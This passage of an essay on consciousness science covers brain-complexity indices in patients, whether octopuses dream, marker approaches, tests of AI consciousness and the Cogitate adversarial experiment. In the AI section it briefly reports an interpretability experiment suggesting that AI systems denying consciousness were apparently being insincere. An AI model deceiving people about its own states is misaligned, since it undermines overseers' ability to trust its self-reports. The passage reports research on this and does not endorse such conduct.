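3. A computer estimates where in the cortex the activity occurred. It writes a 1 for each place and moment at which the pulse made a significant difference, and a 0 for the rest.
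4. A compression algorithm finds how short a description of this table of 1s and 0s can be.
5. The computer adjusts the result for the proportion of 1s in the table, so that a strong response does not get a high score just for being strong.

Compression measures complexity because, as *Consciousness as a Physical Process Caused by the Organization of Energy* notes, more complex strings are less compressible. The string 0101010101010101 is repetitive, so it can be described briefly as "01" eight times, while 0110100010111001 has no such obvious shortcut.

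In a waking brain, the pulse sets off activity that spreads widely and lasts for about 300 milliseconds, according to *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity*. In non-REM sleep, from which people often wake reporting no experience, the first response is larger, but it stays near the coil and soon fades. The index is low in that case, and also when many areas respond in the same way. It is high only when different parts of the cortex affect one another while still responding differently.

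Integrated information theory inspired this idea, but researchers don't have to accept the theory to use the index. They can see whether it works on people who can report. Casali and colleagues also tried it on patients with brain injuries and found these ranges:

| Patients' condition | Index |
|---|---|
| Vegetative state | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 0.32–0.49 |
| Locked-in syndrome (fully aware but almost completely paralysed) | 0.51–0.62 |

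The groups' scores did not overlap, which is impressive. But only two of the patients had locked-in syndrome, and the highest score in the vegetative group was 0.01 below the lowest in the minimally conscious group. Doctors had also diagnosed the first two groups at the bedside, where they can make mistakes.

Casarotto, Rosanova and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, set the cutoff for their index using only people who could later say whether they had been conscious. The 150 participants included healthy people and people with brain injuries who could communicate. Some were awake, while others were asleep or under anaesthesia and said on waking that they had experienced nothing. Some had received ketamine, which can leave people unresponsive, but afterwards described vivid experiences. Counting this group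 as conscious made it possible to check that the index measured more than the ability to respond.

A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious and unconscious conditions perfectly. When the researchers applied it to new patients, 36 of the 38 in a minimally conscious state scored above it. Nine of the 43 in a vegetative state also scored above it, although doctors had found no sign of awareness at the bedside.

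The nine patients may have been conscious, or the index may have been wrong about them. The index's success with the 150 people is a good reason to take seriously the possibility that the patients were conscious, since the researchers had not used bedside diagnoses to choose the cutoff. But the nine patients had brain injuries that might allow a complex response without any experience, and they could not report whether they were experiencing anything. If patients with high scores recovered more often than other patients in a vegetative state, that would be some evidence that they had been conscious, although it would mainly show that their brains were in better condition.

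The test's perfect accuracy among the 150 also depends on what people said when they woke up. Some who reported no experience may have had one and forgotten it. If so, some people with low scores were conscious, and a low score is weaker evidence of unconsciousness than it seems.

Bayne and colleagues think complexity measures already give some support to the natural kind strategy, because these measures have worked in sleep, anaesthesia, coma and other conditions. Other indices also agree with one such measure, the perturbational complexity index. In *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness*, researchers trained a computer to recognise levels of awareness from brain recordings, and its results correlated highly with that index. But both methods used recordings of the brain's response to a pulse, so they are not fully independent and could share errors from the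 recordings.

The pulse and the imagery test make a better comparison, because they are likely to go wrong for different reasons. Deafness can make a conscious patient fail the imagery test but should not affect her response to the pulse. If she passes both, doctors have more reason to believe that she is conscious than either test alone could give them. A high index and a failed imagery test hardly conflict, since the imagery test misses so many people who can follow instructions. A low index would be much more puzzling in a patient who reliably answered questions by imagining tennis. Most doctors would probably conclude that the index was wrong, because her answers would be so close to an ordinary report.

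## Can tests made on humans be carried over to animals and machines?

Researchers could check the magnetic pulse test by asking people afterwards whether they had been conscious, but they can't ask an octopus. Anyone who uses human evidence to decide whether an octopus has experiences must therefore extrapolate, which means drawing a conclusion about something hard to study from something easier to study.

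Extrapolation is routine in science, and it often fails. Negro and Mudrik's *Extrapolating other consciousnesses* gives the example of a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that supplied food and taught mothers about diet. It succeeded there but not in Bangladesh, where families divided the responsibility for feeding children differently. Consciousness may be more like digestion, which works differently in cows and humans, than like falling objects, which follow a universal law. If consciousness did follow a universal law, results from humans would hold everywhere.

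### Is the octopus dreaming?

During some phases of sleep, octopuses' changing skin patterns and neural activity resemble those seen when they are awake. Brown, Paul and Birch, in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, count such phases among the possible signs of experience in animals. People have a similar phase, rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, and often report dreams when they wake from it.

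One way to conclude that the octopus is dreaming is by inference to the best explanation:

1. While an octopus sleeps, its skin and neurons sometimes behave much as they do when it is awake.
2. If the octopus were dreaming, that would explain this behaviour.
3. No other hypothesis explains it as well.
4. So the octopus is probably dreaming.

People reason this way when they see wet streets in the morning and conclude that it rained. In the octopus's case, premise 3 is doubtful, because the circuits that control the skin may simply run through their routines at night without any experience. A defender of the dream hypothesis will answer that in people this kind of sleep usually comes with dreams. But using this fact about people to explain the octopus's skin assumes that active sleep and experience go together in octopuses too, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Philosophers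 of science call this problem the extrapolator's circle.

The argument from analogy avoids the circle:

1. In people, a certain kind of active sleep reliably goes with dreams.
2. Octopuses have phases of active sleep.
3. These phases are similar to the human kind.
4. So the octopus is probably dreaming.

This argument infers that octopuses dream from their similarity to another case, without assuming that dreams explain anything about the octopus. But an octopus has no cortex, and most of its neurons are in its arms. Some differences between the two cases must matter and others must not, and we can't tell which from the analogy alone. Negro and Mudrik call this the problem of difference.

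A common reply is that one example can be enough if the property belongs to a natural kind. If you drop a hen's egg and it breaks, you don't need to drop a seagull's egg to know what will happen, because the shells are made of much the same stuff. But then someone has to show that the correlation between active sleep and dreams in humans reflects a natural kind rather than a coincidence or a human peculiarity.

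Negro and Mudrik discuss an attempt to justify applying human tests to animals by appealing to evolution. Suppose that chimpanzees and people have the same kind of active sleep. If both dream during it, evolution had to produce that combination only once, whereas if only people do, evolution had to produce two versions of active sleep, which is a less simple explanation. This argument is reasonable for chimpanzees but much less helpful for octopuses, whose active sleep may well have evolved separately from ours. It also no longer rests on analogy alone, because favoring the simplest explanation is already a form of inference to the best explanation.

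### Combining the two arguments

Negro and Mudrik therefore recommend a combination called analogical abduction ("abduction" is another word for inference to the best explanation). For the octopus, it goes like this:

1. People have a kind of active sleep.
2. Octopuses have a kind of active sleep.
3. The two are similar in relevant ways.
4. We have a good model of how active sleep is connected with dreams in people.
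5. If octopuses dream, their active sleep and their dreams could be connected in the same way.
6. This hypothesis is better than any other.
7. So the octopus is probably dreaming.

The similarity gives us a reason to consider the hypothesis, and we can use the model to decide which similarities matter. If researchers discovered that people dream when a certain pattern of feedback occurs in the brain, they could look for feedback with the same structure in a sleeping octopus and ignore its arms. Unlike a report, which might be an effect of the dream, the feedback would explain why the dream occurred. Researchers could infer the dream from the feedback, much as you can infer on a freezing morning that your car won't start.

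This probably doesn't remove the circularity completely. Similarity may be a good reason to consider the dream hypothesis, but premise 6 is that the hypothesis is better than its rivals. One rival is that octopuses have active sleep without dreams, and to reject it we still need some reason to think a model of people also holds for molluscs.

Negro and Mudrik admit that the argument is currently weak. Scientists have no established model to put into premise 4, and nobody has said how much similarity is enough. So for now the argument justifies treating the idea that the octopus dreams as a hypothesis worth testing, but not believing it. It is also unclear what would test the hypothesis, since the relevant evidence has already been used to form it. Negro and Mudrik think weakly supported conclusions can still guide decisions about how to treat animals, because waiting for certainty might allow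 a great deal of harm.

### When the mechanism is different

In *Do Mechanisms Matter for Inferences About Consciousness?*, Mckilliam also combines analogy with explanation, but for a different reason. Mckilliam doubts that we infer other creatures' experiences the way astronomers inferred that Neptune existed, which was because it would explain peculiarities in the orbit of Uranus. An intelligent being with no experiences could explain human behaviour in terms of beliefs, plans and brain processes, and would have no reason to add that any of these feel like something. We add this because we know from our own case what it is to have experiences.

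He compares the inference to one about chillies. If you bite into a chilli and find it hot, you can reasonably expect the others on the same bush to be hot too. They would be alike because they grew on the same plant in the same conditions, even though their heat doesn't explain why they are on the bush. If you learned that someone had grafted another variety onto half the bush, you would have to reconsider.

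On this view, behaviour is evidence of experience only if we have reason to think that a mechanism similar to ours produces it. Suppose researchers show an animal pictures and hide some of them with a mask. In people, masking interferes with several abilities together, such as quickly learning that a pattern has reversed and combining information from different senses. If masking switched off the same abilities in the animal, Mckilliam would regard this as compelling evidence that the animal processes information in the way that feels like something in us. But if its brain turned out to have only one mode of processing, where ours has separate conscious and unconscious ones, the results would no longer help us tell whether the animal is conscious.

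Two mechanisms can be similar even if they are made of different materials. Mckilliam uses mousetraps as an example. In a spring trap, a trigger detects the mouse and a bar holds it. Another trap uses a beer can that spins on a stick above a bucket. The can detects the mouse and the bucket holds it, so one simple model describes both traps. A glue trap also catches mice, but nothing in it detects them, so the model does not fit. Fish have no neocortex, but the global workspace model fits their brains reasonably well, and Mckilliam thinks this may be enough to count their behaviour as evidence.

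This is a more useful standard than general resemblance, but much depends on how detailed the model is. A great many systems have a "workspace" if the word means any place where information comes together, but no fish has one if it means a certain arrangement of human cells. Mckilliam suggests choosing the level of detail that best explains why the signs of consciousness occur together. That might identify the right mechanism for the signs, but a philosopher who thinks pain is the firing of human nerve fibres will deny that it is the right mechanism for experience.

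### Markers instead of a theory

Many researchers try to study animal consciousness without a general theory of consciousness. They collect behavioural and neural signs of consciousness, called markers, and become more confident that an animal is conscious as it shows more of them. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls his version "theory-light" because it assumes little more than that consciousness helps creatures do certain things.

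One marker is unlimited associative learning. Many animals can learn that a smell means food, but this kind of learning is much more demanding. The animal has to be able to:

- learn about a new combination of features, such as a circle with dots in particular places
- connect the combination with a reward that arrives after the combination has disappeared
- learn that something else predicts the combination
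- change its response when the combination starts to predict something bad

Brown and colleagues object to calling this a single test. The idea is a hypothesis that one mechanism makes all these abilities possible and that having the mechanism is enough for at least a minimal kind of consciousness. An animal could have some of the abilities and lack others, which would count against the hypothesis.

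They also list other groups of markers. Some animals seem to weigh feelings against other information when deciding what to do, or to consider possible actions before choosing one. Others behave as if they were monitoring their own confidence.

The approach is less neutral than it looks, because it assumes that consciousness helps with certain abilities. *Representational markers of consciousness* objects that this assumption conflicts with some theories. According to higher-order theories, an animal might have these abilities without representing its own mental states, and so without being conscious. According to recurrent processing theory, an animal might have experiences that do not help it in these ways. Someone who relied on the markers could therefore count an unconscious animal as conscious or miss a conscious one.

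Ludwig (2025), in *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness*, thinks the marker approach should replace the search for a general theory altogether. His argument is roughly this:

1. A general theory has to identify features that every conscious being has.
2. Conscious beings are so varied that any such claim will probably have exceptions, and nobody could check it against every experience there will ever be.
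3. A marker needs only to be absent from unconscious processes, and different markers can cover different creatures.
4. So researchers should look for many markers and stop looking for one theory.

Ludwig uses Block's example of infants, who lose interest in a colour they have seen repeatedly. This loss of interest may be a marker of experience, but Block argues that the infants neither broadcast the colour globally nor represent their own seeing of it. If he is right, global workspace theory and higher-order theories both leave out a kind of experience. Ludwig compares a general theory of consciousness to a screwdriver that would fit every possible screw.

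Premise 2 is plausible, but it causes trouble for markers too, because the claim that no unconscious process anywhere has a certain feature is just as hard to check as the claim that every conscious process has it. Ludwig can answer that each marker needs to hold only within a limited range of creatures. But researchers mostly establish markers in humans, so before using one on an octopus they have to decide whether octopuses are within its range, which raises the problem of difference again.

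The philosopher Kristin Andrews points out that *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that many people assume has no experiences, has some of the proposed markers of consciousness, such as molecules resembling the hormone oxytocin. She concludes that markers are unreliable without a secure theory. Ludwig replies that we should lose confidence in those markers and look for better ones. This is good advice if the worm is unconscious, but that is the kind of question markers were meant to answer. Andrews herself has proposed that scientists start by assuming that all animals are conscious.

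### Which creatures should come first?

Researchers could use the natural kind strategy to improve a list of markers, but they have to decide which creatures to study first. Bayne and colleagues want to start with people who can report their experiences, then study infants, fetuses and unresponsive patients, and then animals and machines.

Brown and colleagues think the first phase should include a wide range of animals. Researchers can give many tests to many species at different stages of life, which makes it much easier to see which results go together. An unresponsive patient can take very few of these tests. Brown and colleagues also ask why a patient in a coma should count as closer to a healthy adult than an active animal does. They were puzzled that Bayne and colleagues marked the perturbational complexity index as possibly applicable to AI systems but not to birds.

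Bayne, Seth and colleagues reply in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* that they did not want to leave animals until last. They had grouped our close animal relatives with infants and unresponsive patients. But they insist that human reports have priority. For example, researchers associate REM-like sleep with experience only because people have woken up and described their dreams. They also ask which animals Brown and colleagues would include in the first phase, since few people would want to start with placozoans, which are among the simplest animals.

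Without human reports, nobody would have a reason to connect an octopus's changing skin with dreams. But human patients are a poor source of evidence about whether learning, planning and active sleep cluster together, because so many of them can't do the tasks. Researchers could give human reports priority and still study many animals early. The two sides would then disagree mostly about how to measure closeness to adult humans. Bayne and colleagues acknowledge that a newborn is closer than an octopus by some measures, and that the octopus may be closer by others.

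The markers in the cluster might not appear together even in early human development. Bayne and colleagues have used one set of markers to argue that consciousness begins in the last three months of pregnancy. *Cluster kinds and the developmental origins of consciousness* (2024) replies that other markers suggest it begins later, but still favours the cluster approach.

A 2026 preprint, *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts*, examines whether any single cluster of abilities occurs together across humans, animals and machines. Suppose an octopus learns flexibly but never notices when a longer pattern of events changes, although in people the two abilities go together. The octopus might be unconscious, or the pattern test might not suit octopuses. Or humans and octopuses might not share a natural kind of consciousness, in which case the human cluster would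 be the wrong thing to look for in octopuses.

The preprint proposes a statistical model in which an unobserved factor explains why the signs correlate. Researchers would state how similar two populations are in their bodies, internal organisation and ways of learning, and these judgements would determine how much results from one population changed their beliefs about the other. Others could then at least criticise the assumptions. However, the preprint is a plan for research and does not report whether the cluster of signs seen in humans has persisted.

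### Machines that learned to talk from us

Love denies that science can say whether a machine is conscious, but even researchers who disagree with him find machines harder to assess than animals. Negro and Mudrik give three reasons. Machines do not share our evolutionary history. People disagree about whether consciousness depends on biological material. And if engineers built a machine to show signs of consciousness, its design offers another explanation for those signs.

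The philosopher Susan Schneider's AI Consciousness Test tries to address the last of these. Researchers keep an AI system isolated, or "boxed", and see whether it spontaneously develops ideas about inner experience and uses them appropriately. A system that had never encountered human talk about consciousness and began to wonder whether it could survive the loss of its body would be very interesting. But a chatbot learns from human writing, which often discusses pain, dreams and philosophy, so its use of these ideas is not spontaneous in the sense the test requires.

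In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) argue more broadly that when a machine is designed to imitate the outward signs of consciousness, we can't infer consciousness as the best explanation of those signs, because the imitation explains them.

Probability makes it clear how weak the evidence from talk is. The odds that a system is conscious, after you observe a sign, are the odds you gave before, multiplied by this ratio:

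probability of the sign if the system is conscious ÷ probability of the sign if it is not

Suppose you initially give a chatbot a 10 percent chance of being conscious. You think there is a 95 percent chance it would talk convincingly about its feelings if it were conscious, and a 90 percent chance if it were not, because it has learned from people who talk that way. Hearing it do so should raise your estimate only to about 10.5 percent. A sign that was ten times as likely in a conscious system as in one that wasn't would raise it to about 53 percent.

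A chatbot's denials are weak evidence too, since companies can train it to deny being conscious. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* describes an experiment that used a kind of lie detector on AI systems' internal activity. Systems that said they were conscious seemed to be sincere, and systems that denied it seemed to be lying. But this result might also be an effect of learning from human text, in which nearly every speaker is conscious.

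Many researchers therefore examine how a machine works internally. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) listed 14 indicators of consciousness drawn from several scientific theories. An assessor using global workspace theory, for example, would check whether separate modules share information through a common system. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the AI systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building systems that have the indicators. Butlin, Bayne and colleagues (2026) return to the problem of mimicry in *Consciousness indicators, mimicry, and internal variants*.

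Researchers can use the list without choosing one of the theories, but they must assume that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. According to *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), Butlin and colleagues adopt this version of functionalism, called computational functionalism, as a working hypothesis. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living cells will not conclude that a computer is conscious just because it has a global workspace.

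Even a functionalist would have trouble saying how much each indicator should count. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* (2026) points out that calibrating the indicators would require machines that researchers already knew to be conscious or unconscious. Casarotto and colleagues had 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, but there is no comparable group of machines. The commentary suggests experiments that preserve some features of a biological system and vary others, to see which connections between the features survive. These could show that a particular inference from brains to machines is wrong, but they would not provide machines already known to be conscious or unconscious.

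## Have experiments been able to decide between theories?

The indicators of consciousness that researchers look for in machines come from several theories that disagree with each other. Experiments on people might show which theory to rely on. Researchers have gathered evidence for each leading theory, but have usually tested them one at a time.

*The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories* (Yaron et al., 2022) collects 412 experiments that researchers had interpreted in light of at least one of four leading theories. Yaron and colleagues could predict which theory an experiment supported from the researchers' choice of methods, without using the findings. Only 7 percent of the experiments tested more than one theory, and only about 15 percent challenged a theory.

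The binocular rivalry experiment by Frässle and his colleagues suggests how a study's methods can favour one theory. The differences they found at the front of the brain disappeared when people stopped reporting what they saw, so a researcher who always asks for reports is more likely to find support for a theory that emphasises the front of the brain.

### Agreeing on a test in advance

Adversarial collaborations are meant to avoid this problem. Researchers who disagree design an experiment together and state beforehand which results would count against each side. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came up with the idea, and the Cogitate project applied it to global workspace theory and integrated information theory. The Cogitate Consortium credits Tononi, Koch and Chalmers with helping to develop the predictions, along with Stanislas Dehaene, a leading supporter of global workspace theory.

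Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, published the plan and said they hoped for decisive evidence. Supporters of both theories had endorsed the predictions, but laboratories with no stake in either theory would collect the data. The main predictions were these:

| Question | Global workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
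|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what people see? | In the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, as well as further back | Mostly at the back of the brain, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex |
| When is the activity present? | In a short burst when a picture appears and another when it disappears | For as long as people see the picture |
| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | Those specialised areas and the earliest visual areas, throughout |

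Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported the results in *Nature*. They had tested 256 people using three methods with different weaknesses:

- Functional MRI (120 people) tracks blood flow throughout the brain, but slowly.
- Magnetoencephalography, or MEG (102 people), detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. It is fast but less precise about location.
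- Electrodes inside the brain (34 people with epilepsy) are precise about both time and place, but they cover only some parts of the brain.

Participants watched faces, objects, letters and made-up letters appear one at a time in the middle of a screen. Each picture lasted 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and showed its subject from the front, left or right. Before each block, participants learned which two pictures to look out for. In some blocks these were a particular face and a particular object, and the letters and made-up letters were irrelevant to the task. In other blocks, the faces and objects were irrelevant.

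Participants responded only to the targets, so the researchers could study pictures that people clearly saw but did not have to report. They ran a separate experiment with a surprise memory test and concluded from it that people were conscious of the irrelevant pictures.

### The results

To find out which parts of the brain carried information about what a person was seeing, the researchers trained a computer to tell faces from objects using brain activity. It was right more than 95 percent of the time with recordings from electrodes at the back of the brain, and about 70 percent of the time with recordings from the prefrontal cortex, where guessing would give 50 percent. The computer had learned from trials in which the pictures were irrelevant to the person's task and still succeeded on trials in which they mattered, so the prefrontal signal did not depend on the task. This result supported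 global workspace theory.

Finer details were much harder to decode from the prefrontal cortex. The researchers found no information there about which individual face or object someone was seeing. The computer could decode which way a face was pointing from the back of the brain, but not from prefrontal electrodes or MRI. Using prefrontal MEG signals, it was right 35 percent of the time, barely above the chance level of 33 percent, and those signals may have leaked from areas further back. People plainly saw which way the faces were pointing, so if the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything people experience, this information should have been there.

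Supporters of integrated information theory correctly predicted that adding prefrontal recordings to those from the back of the brain would not improve the computer's accuracy. But this result does not favour their theory over global workspace theory, which holds that the prefrontal cortex passes on information that other areas already have.

Integrated information theory's prediction about timing met the agreed standard, but only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recorded activity that lasted about as long as the picture did. Of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, only 8 showed such lasting activity. Information about which way a face was pointing also faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen.

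Global workspace theory did worse. In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted bursts both when it appeared and when it disappeared. The same analysis found this pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. A looser search found one prefrontal electrode with two bursts, both earlier than predicted.

The agreed measure of synchrony supported neither theory. The specialised areas synchronised with the earliest visual areas, but only briefly and at low frequencies. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted high-frequency synchrony that lasted as long as the experience, and Ferrante and colleagues consider its absence the most direct challenge to the theory. They then tested whether signals in different areas grew stronger and weaker together, and found brief links between the prefrontal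 cortex and the specialised areas, as global workspace theory predicts. However, they had not agreed in advance to rely on this second measure.

Because everyone could see every picture, the researchers could not compare seen pictures with unseen ones. Activity that lasts as long as a picture may just reflect the light reaching the eyes. Ferrante and colleagues answer that they wanted to run tests the theories could fail, not to find the neural correlate of consciousness. If a process is necessary for seeing, it should occur whenever someone clearly sees something, so its absence is much stronger evidence against a theory that requires it than its presence is in favor.

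### How each side replied

Supporters of integrated information theory said the results corroborated their claim that areas at the back of the brain are sufficient for consciousness. That overstates the results, because the experiment included no pictures that participants failed to see, so it could not show what is sufficient for seeing a picture.

They blamed the missing synchrony mainly on a shortage of electrodes. Only 12 were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The shortage is a good reason not to give the failure too much weight. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. That may be true, but they proposed it after seeing the data, so it needs a new test.

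Naccache, Sergent and colleagues (2025), in *GNW theoretical framework*, defended global workspace theory. They pointed out that the prefrontal cortex responded when a picture appeared, regardless of how long it lasted or whether it mattered to the task. They also argued that the theory's most central predictions are about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, and that nobody can test those predictions using only visible pictures. The original plan included a second experiment, in which the researchers would distract people so they missed some pictures.

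The lack of a response when a picture disappeared is harder to explain away. According to the 2023 plan, the theory predicts a second burst only if people consciously detect the disappearance, and participants may not have noticed when irrelevant pictures vanished. Ferrante and colleagues find this implausible because replacing a picture with a blank screen clearly changes what someone experiences. Researchers could ask participants whether they noticed, but that would make the disappearance part of the task.

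### Why the failures refuted neither theory

Nobody can derive a prediction about electrodes from integrated information theory alone. The prediction about synchrony depended on several assumptions:

1. Consciousness is a system's integrated cause-effect structure.
2. In humans, the relevant system is mainly at the back of the brain.
3. When parts of this system contribute to one experience, they synchronise at high frequencies.
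4. The researchers had enough electrodes in the right places to detect this.
5. So they should find high-frequency synchrony for as long as someone sees a picture.

They did not find it, so at least one of the first four statements is false, but the experiment cannot show which. Supporters gave up the fourth and were willing to revise the third, which left the core of the theory intact. Global workspace theorists can similarly keep the idea of broadcasting and change their account of what the prefrontal cortex does. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested proposals about how the brain implements each theory, because the core of either theory is hard to test directly.

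Protecting a theory in this way can be reasonable. Astronomers successfully defended Newton's theory of gravity by inferring that Neptune existed. But when Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, some of them proposed another unseen planet, which did not exist. Physicists needed a new theory of gravity to explain Mercury's orbit.

Consciousness researchers have no agreed way to tell which kind of case they are in. Kirkeby-Hinrup (2024) points out in *Quantifying empirical support for theories of consciousness* that nobody has said how many failed predictions should make a theory's supporters abandon it. They may revise it instead, and testing the revised version could require another multi-year project costing millions of dollars. Melloni quoted Kahneman's remark that "no one changes their mind" when she presented Cogitate's first results in 2023.

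*Methodological issues in consciousness research* (Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues, 2025) examined some of the most widely debated evidence from older disputes and concluded that it had done little to advance the debates between theories.

### When theories share a prediction

Even a clear result might not have singled out one theory. Recurrent processing theory also gives the back of the brain the main role in visual experience, so integrated information theory's success there supports both. In some higher-order theories, the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of what people see, so the missing information about orientation is as much a problem for them as for global workspace theory. It is not a problem for other higher-order theories, in which the prefrontal cortex only makes content from elsewhere conscious.

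In *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) say they think this problem is widespread. In an audit published that October, they checked whether 12 accounts of consciousness made predictions in each of 10 areas. Ten of the accounts concerned what happens when someone becomes conscious of something, and the other two how consciousness evolved. Of those ten, six made explicit predictions about activity in the cortex, and the auditors read three more as implying some. Only one of the ten made an explicit prediction about how the number of competing actions a person is considering affects consciousness.

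The experiments they examined were similarly narrow. Of 45 experiments that addressed a theory, 32 used emotionally neutral pictures and none used pleasant or unpleasant material. Under the loosest inclusion rules, 6 of 57 used such material.

These figures do not describe the whole field, because the auditors deliberately chose which accounts and experiments to include. Three of the ten areas also overlap with the auditors' own theory. When they repeated the exercise using the 12 categories from Yaron and colleagues' database, every category had a prediction from at least one account, so the gaps depend partly on how the subject is divided. The paper's other author independently classified the accounts and agreed in 115 of 120 cases, though agreement from someone outside the project would be stronger evidence.

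An experiment can favour one theory over another only if both make predictions about the same thing and those predictions differ. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige recognise this, and found only one area in which theories seemed to make opposite predictions that nobody had tested.

That area concerns conflicts within the body that do not involve voluntary muscles. One group of theories holds that such conflicts never require consciousness, while the auditors interpret some others as implying that they can require it. To test this, researchers would need a way to detect awareness of internal bodily states without asking for reports, and no validated method exists.

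### Is integrated information theory science?

In September 2023, soon after Cogitate announced its first results, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented it as a leading theory that had passed a serious test. They argued that the experiment had tested claims about brain areas, and that these claims had little to do with the theory's core, which they considered untestable. They also worried that the theory could imply that very simple systems are conscious and might influence debates about fetuses or unresponsive patients.

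Defenders replied that when a theory's supporters commit to a prediction in advance and then admit that it failed, they are treating the theory much as a scientific theory should be treated. In 2025, Tononi and others described the quarrel as a clash between researchers who start from experience and those who start from what the brain does. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige take no side and see the dispute as part of a broader one about whether evidence can refute any theory of consciousness.

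The critics are right that Cogitate did not test the central claim of integrated information theory. Nobody can calculate Φ for anything as complex as a human brain, so nobody can check directly whether it varies with experience. But Cogitate did not directly test the central claim of global workspace theory either, and few people call that theory pseudoscience. Implausible implications are a reason to doubt a theory, but they do not make it unscientific. The fairest complaint is that some news coverage treated support for integrated information theory's claim about location in the brain as support for the whole theory.

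### Monkeys and mice

Researchers can more directly test whether the prefrontal cortex is necessary by interfering with it. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to do this in two macaques and up to 20 mice. The animals will do a task like the one in Cogitate while probes record the activity of individual neurons.

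The macaques will move their eyes when they see a target face or object. Some of the mice will lick a spout when they see vertical stripes, and others when they hear a certain tone. On some trials with irrelevant stimuli, the researchers will electrically stimulate the macaques' prefrontal cortex, or use light to silence the mice's, for about half a second. They will then measure how well they can still identify the stimulus from activity further back in the brain.

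For global workspace theory to pass, the interference must change how well researchers can identify the stimulus from activity in the parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, and in mice it must make identification worse. For integrated information theory to pass, they must still identify the stimulus from activity in the parietal or sensory areas better than chance. Both theories could therefore pass. If accuracy in mice fell from 90 percent to 70 percent, for example, the prefrontal cortex would seem to matter, but some of the information would remain.

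The protocol also shows that a theory can change between tests. In the 2023 plan, activity in the workspace could die down after the first burst while the brain stored the information silently. In the new protocol, the workspace actively maintains the information for as long as the animal is conscious of it, and the theory no longer makes a strong prediction about what happens when the stimulus disappears. These changes may be improvements, but they make it harder to compare the two experiments.

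Gibbons and colleagues have not yet published results, and they say they will not treat them as definitive proof for or against any theory. They assume that the animals consciously perceive the clear, long-lasting stimuli. The mice cannot say whether silencing their prefrontal cortex changes what they experience. If neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex still distinguished two tones after this silencing, a global workspace theorist could reply that the mouse was processing the tones unconsciously.

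### Where and when, but not what

Cogitate and the animal experiments test claims about where and when the brain responds. Their results, like those of the rivalry experiments in monkeys, are compatible with most positions on the mind-body problem, including dualism and the identity theory.

Integrated information theory conflicts with functionalism, but a functionalist could still accept that the back of the human brain is mainly responsible for visual experience, because functionalism concerns what the brain does to produce experience, not where in the brain this happens.

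## Does reliance on reports make theories impossible to test?

When researchers test a theory of consciousness, they compare the experience it predicts with the experience that someone's reports or behaviour suggest. Kleiner and Hoel (2021) argue in *Falsification and consciousness* that this procedure leads to a dilemma. If reports can stay the same while the data behind the prediction change, some possible system already refutes the theory. If the reports completely determine the prediction, no experiment could refute the theory.

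### Predicted and inferred experiences

Suppose a woman in a brain scanner sees a face and a house in binocular rivalry, and presses a button whenever she sees the face. The experiment yields a dataset, which Kleiner and Hoel call o. It contains internal data (the scan) and report data (the button presses). The researchers use these in two ways:

- They apply the theory to the internal data to get a predicted experience, pred(o).
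- They interpret the report data to get an inferred experience, inf(o).

Suppose the theory predicts that the subject is seeing the house, pred(o), but researchers infer from the button press that the subject is seeing the face, inf(o). Given this mismatch, either the theory is false or the researchers were wrong to trust the button press. "Report" here also covers eye movements in no-report experiments and the outputs of a machine.

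A substitution replaces one system with another that gives the same reports but for which the theory predicts an incompatible experience. Any substitution produces a mismatch:

1. The two systems give the same reports.
2. The experimenter infers experiences only from reports, and so infers the same experience for both.
3. The theory predicts incompatible experiences for them.
4. One inferred experience cannot match two incompatible predictions.
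5. So the prediction and the inference disagree for at least one of the systems.

### A network with a loop and a network without one

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) had already raised this problem for integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory, which both hold that consciousness requires feedback.

A very small network is enough to show how unfolding works. A light may flash at any of three moments, and the network has to answer "yes" if it flashed at all. The network has two units, A and B, which both start off. At each moment, A is on if the light is flashing or if B was on a moment earlier, and B is on if A was on a moment earlier. The answer is "yes" if either unit is on at the end. If the light flashes only at the second moment, this happens:

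| Moment | Light | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | On | Off |
| 3 | Off | Off | On |

To unfold the network, we build three pairs of units instead of one. The first pair receives the light signal from the first moment and passes its state to the second pair. The second pair combines that state with the signal from the second moment and passes the result to the third, which does the same with the last signal. No signal travels back. Each row of the table now describes a different pair, rather than the same pair at a different moment. Both networks give the right answer for all eight possible sequences of flashes.

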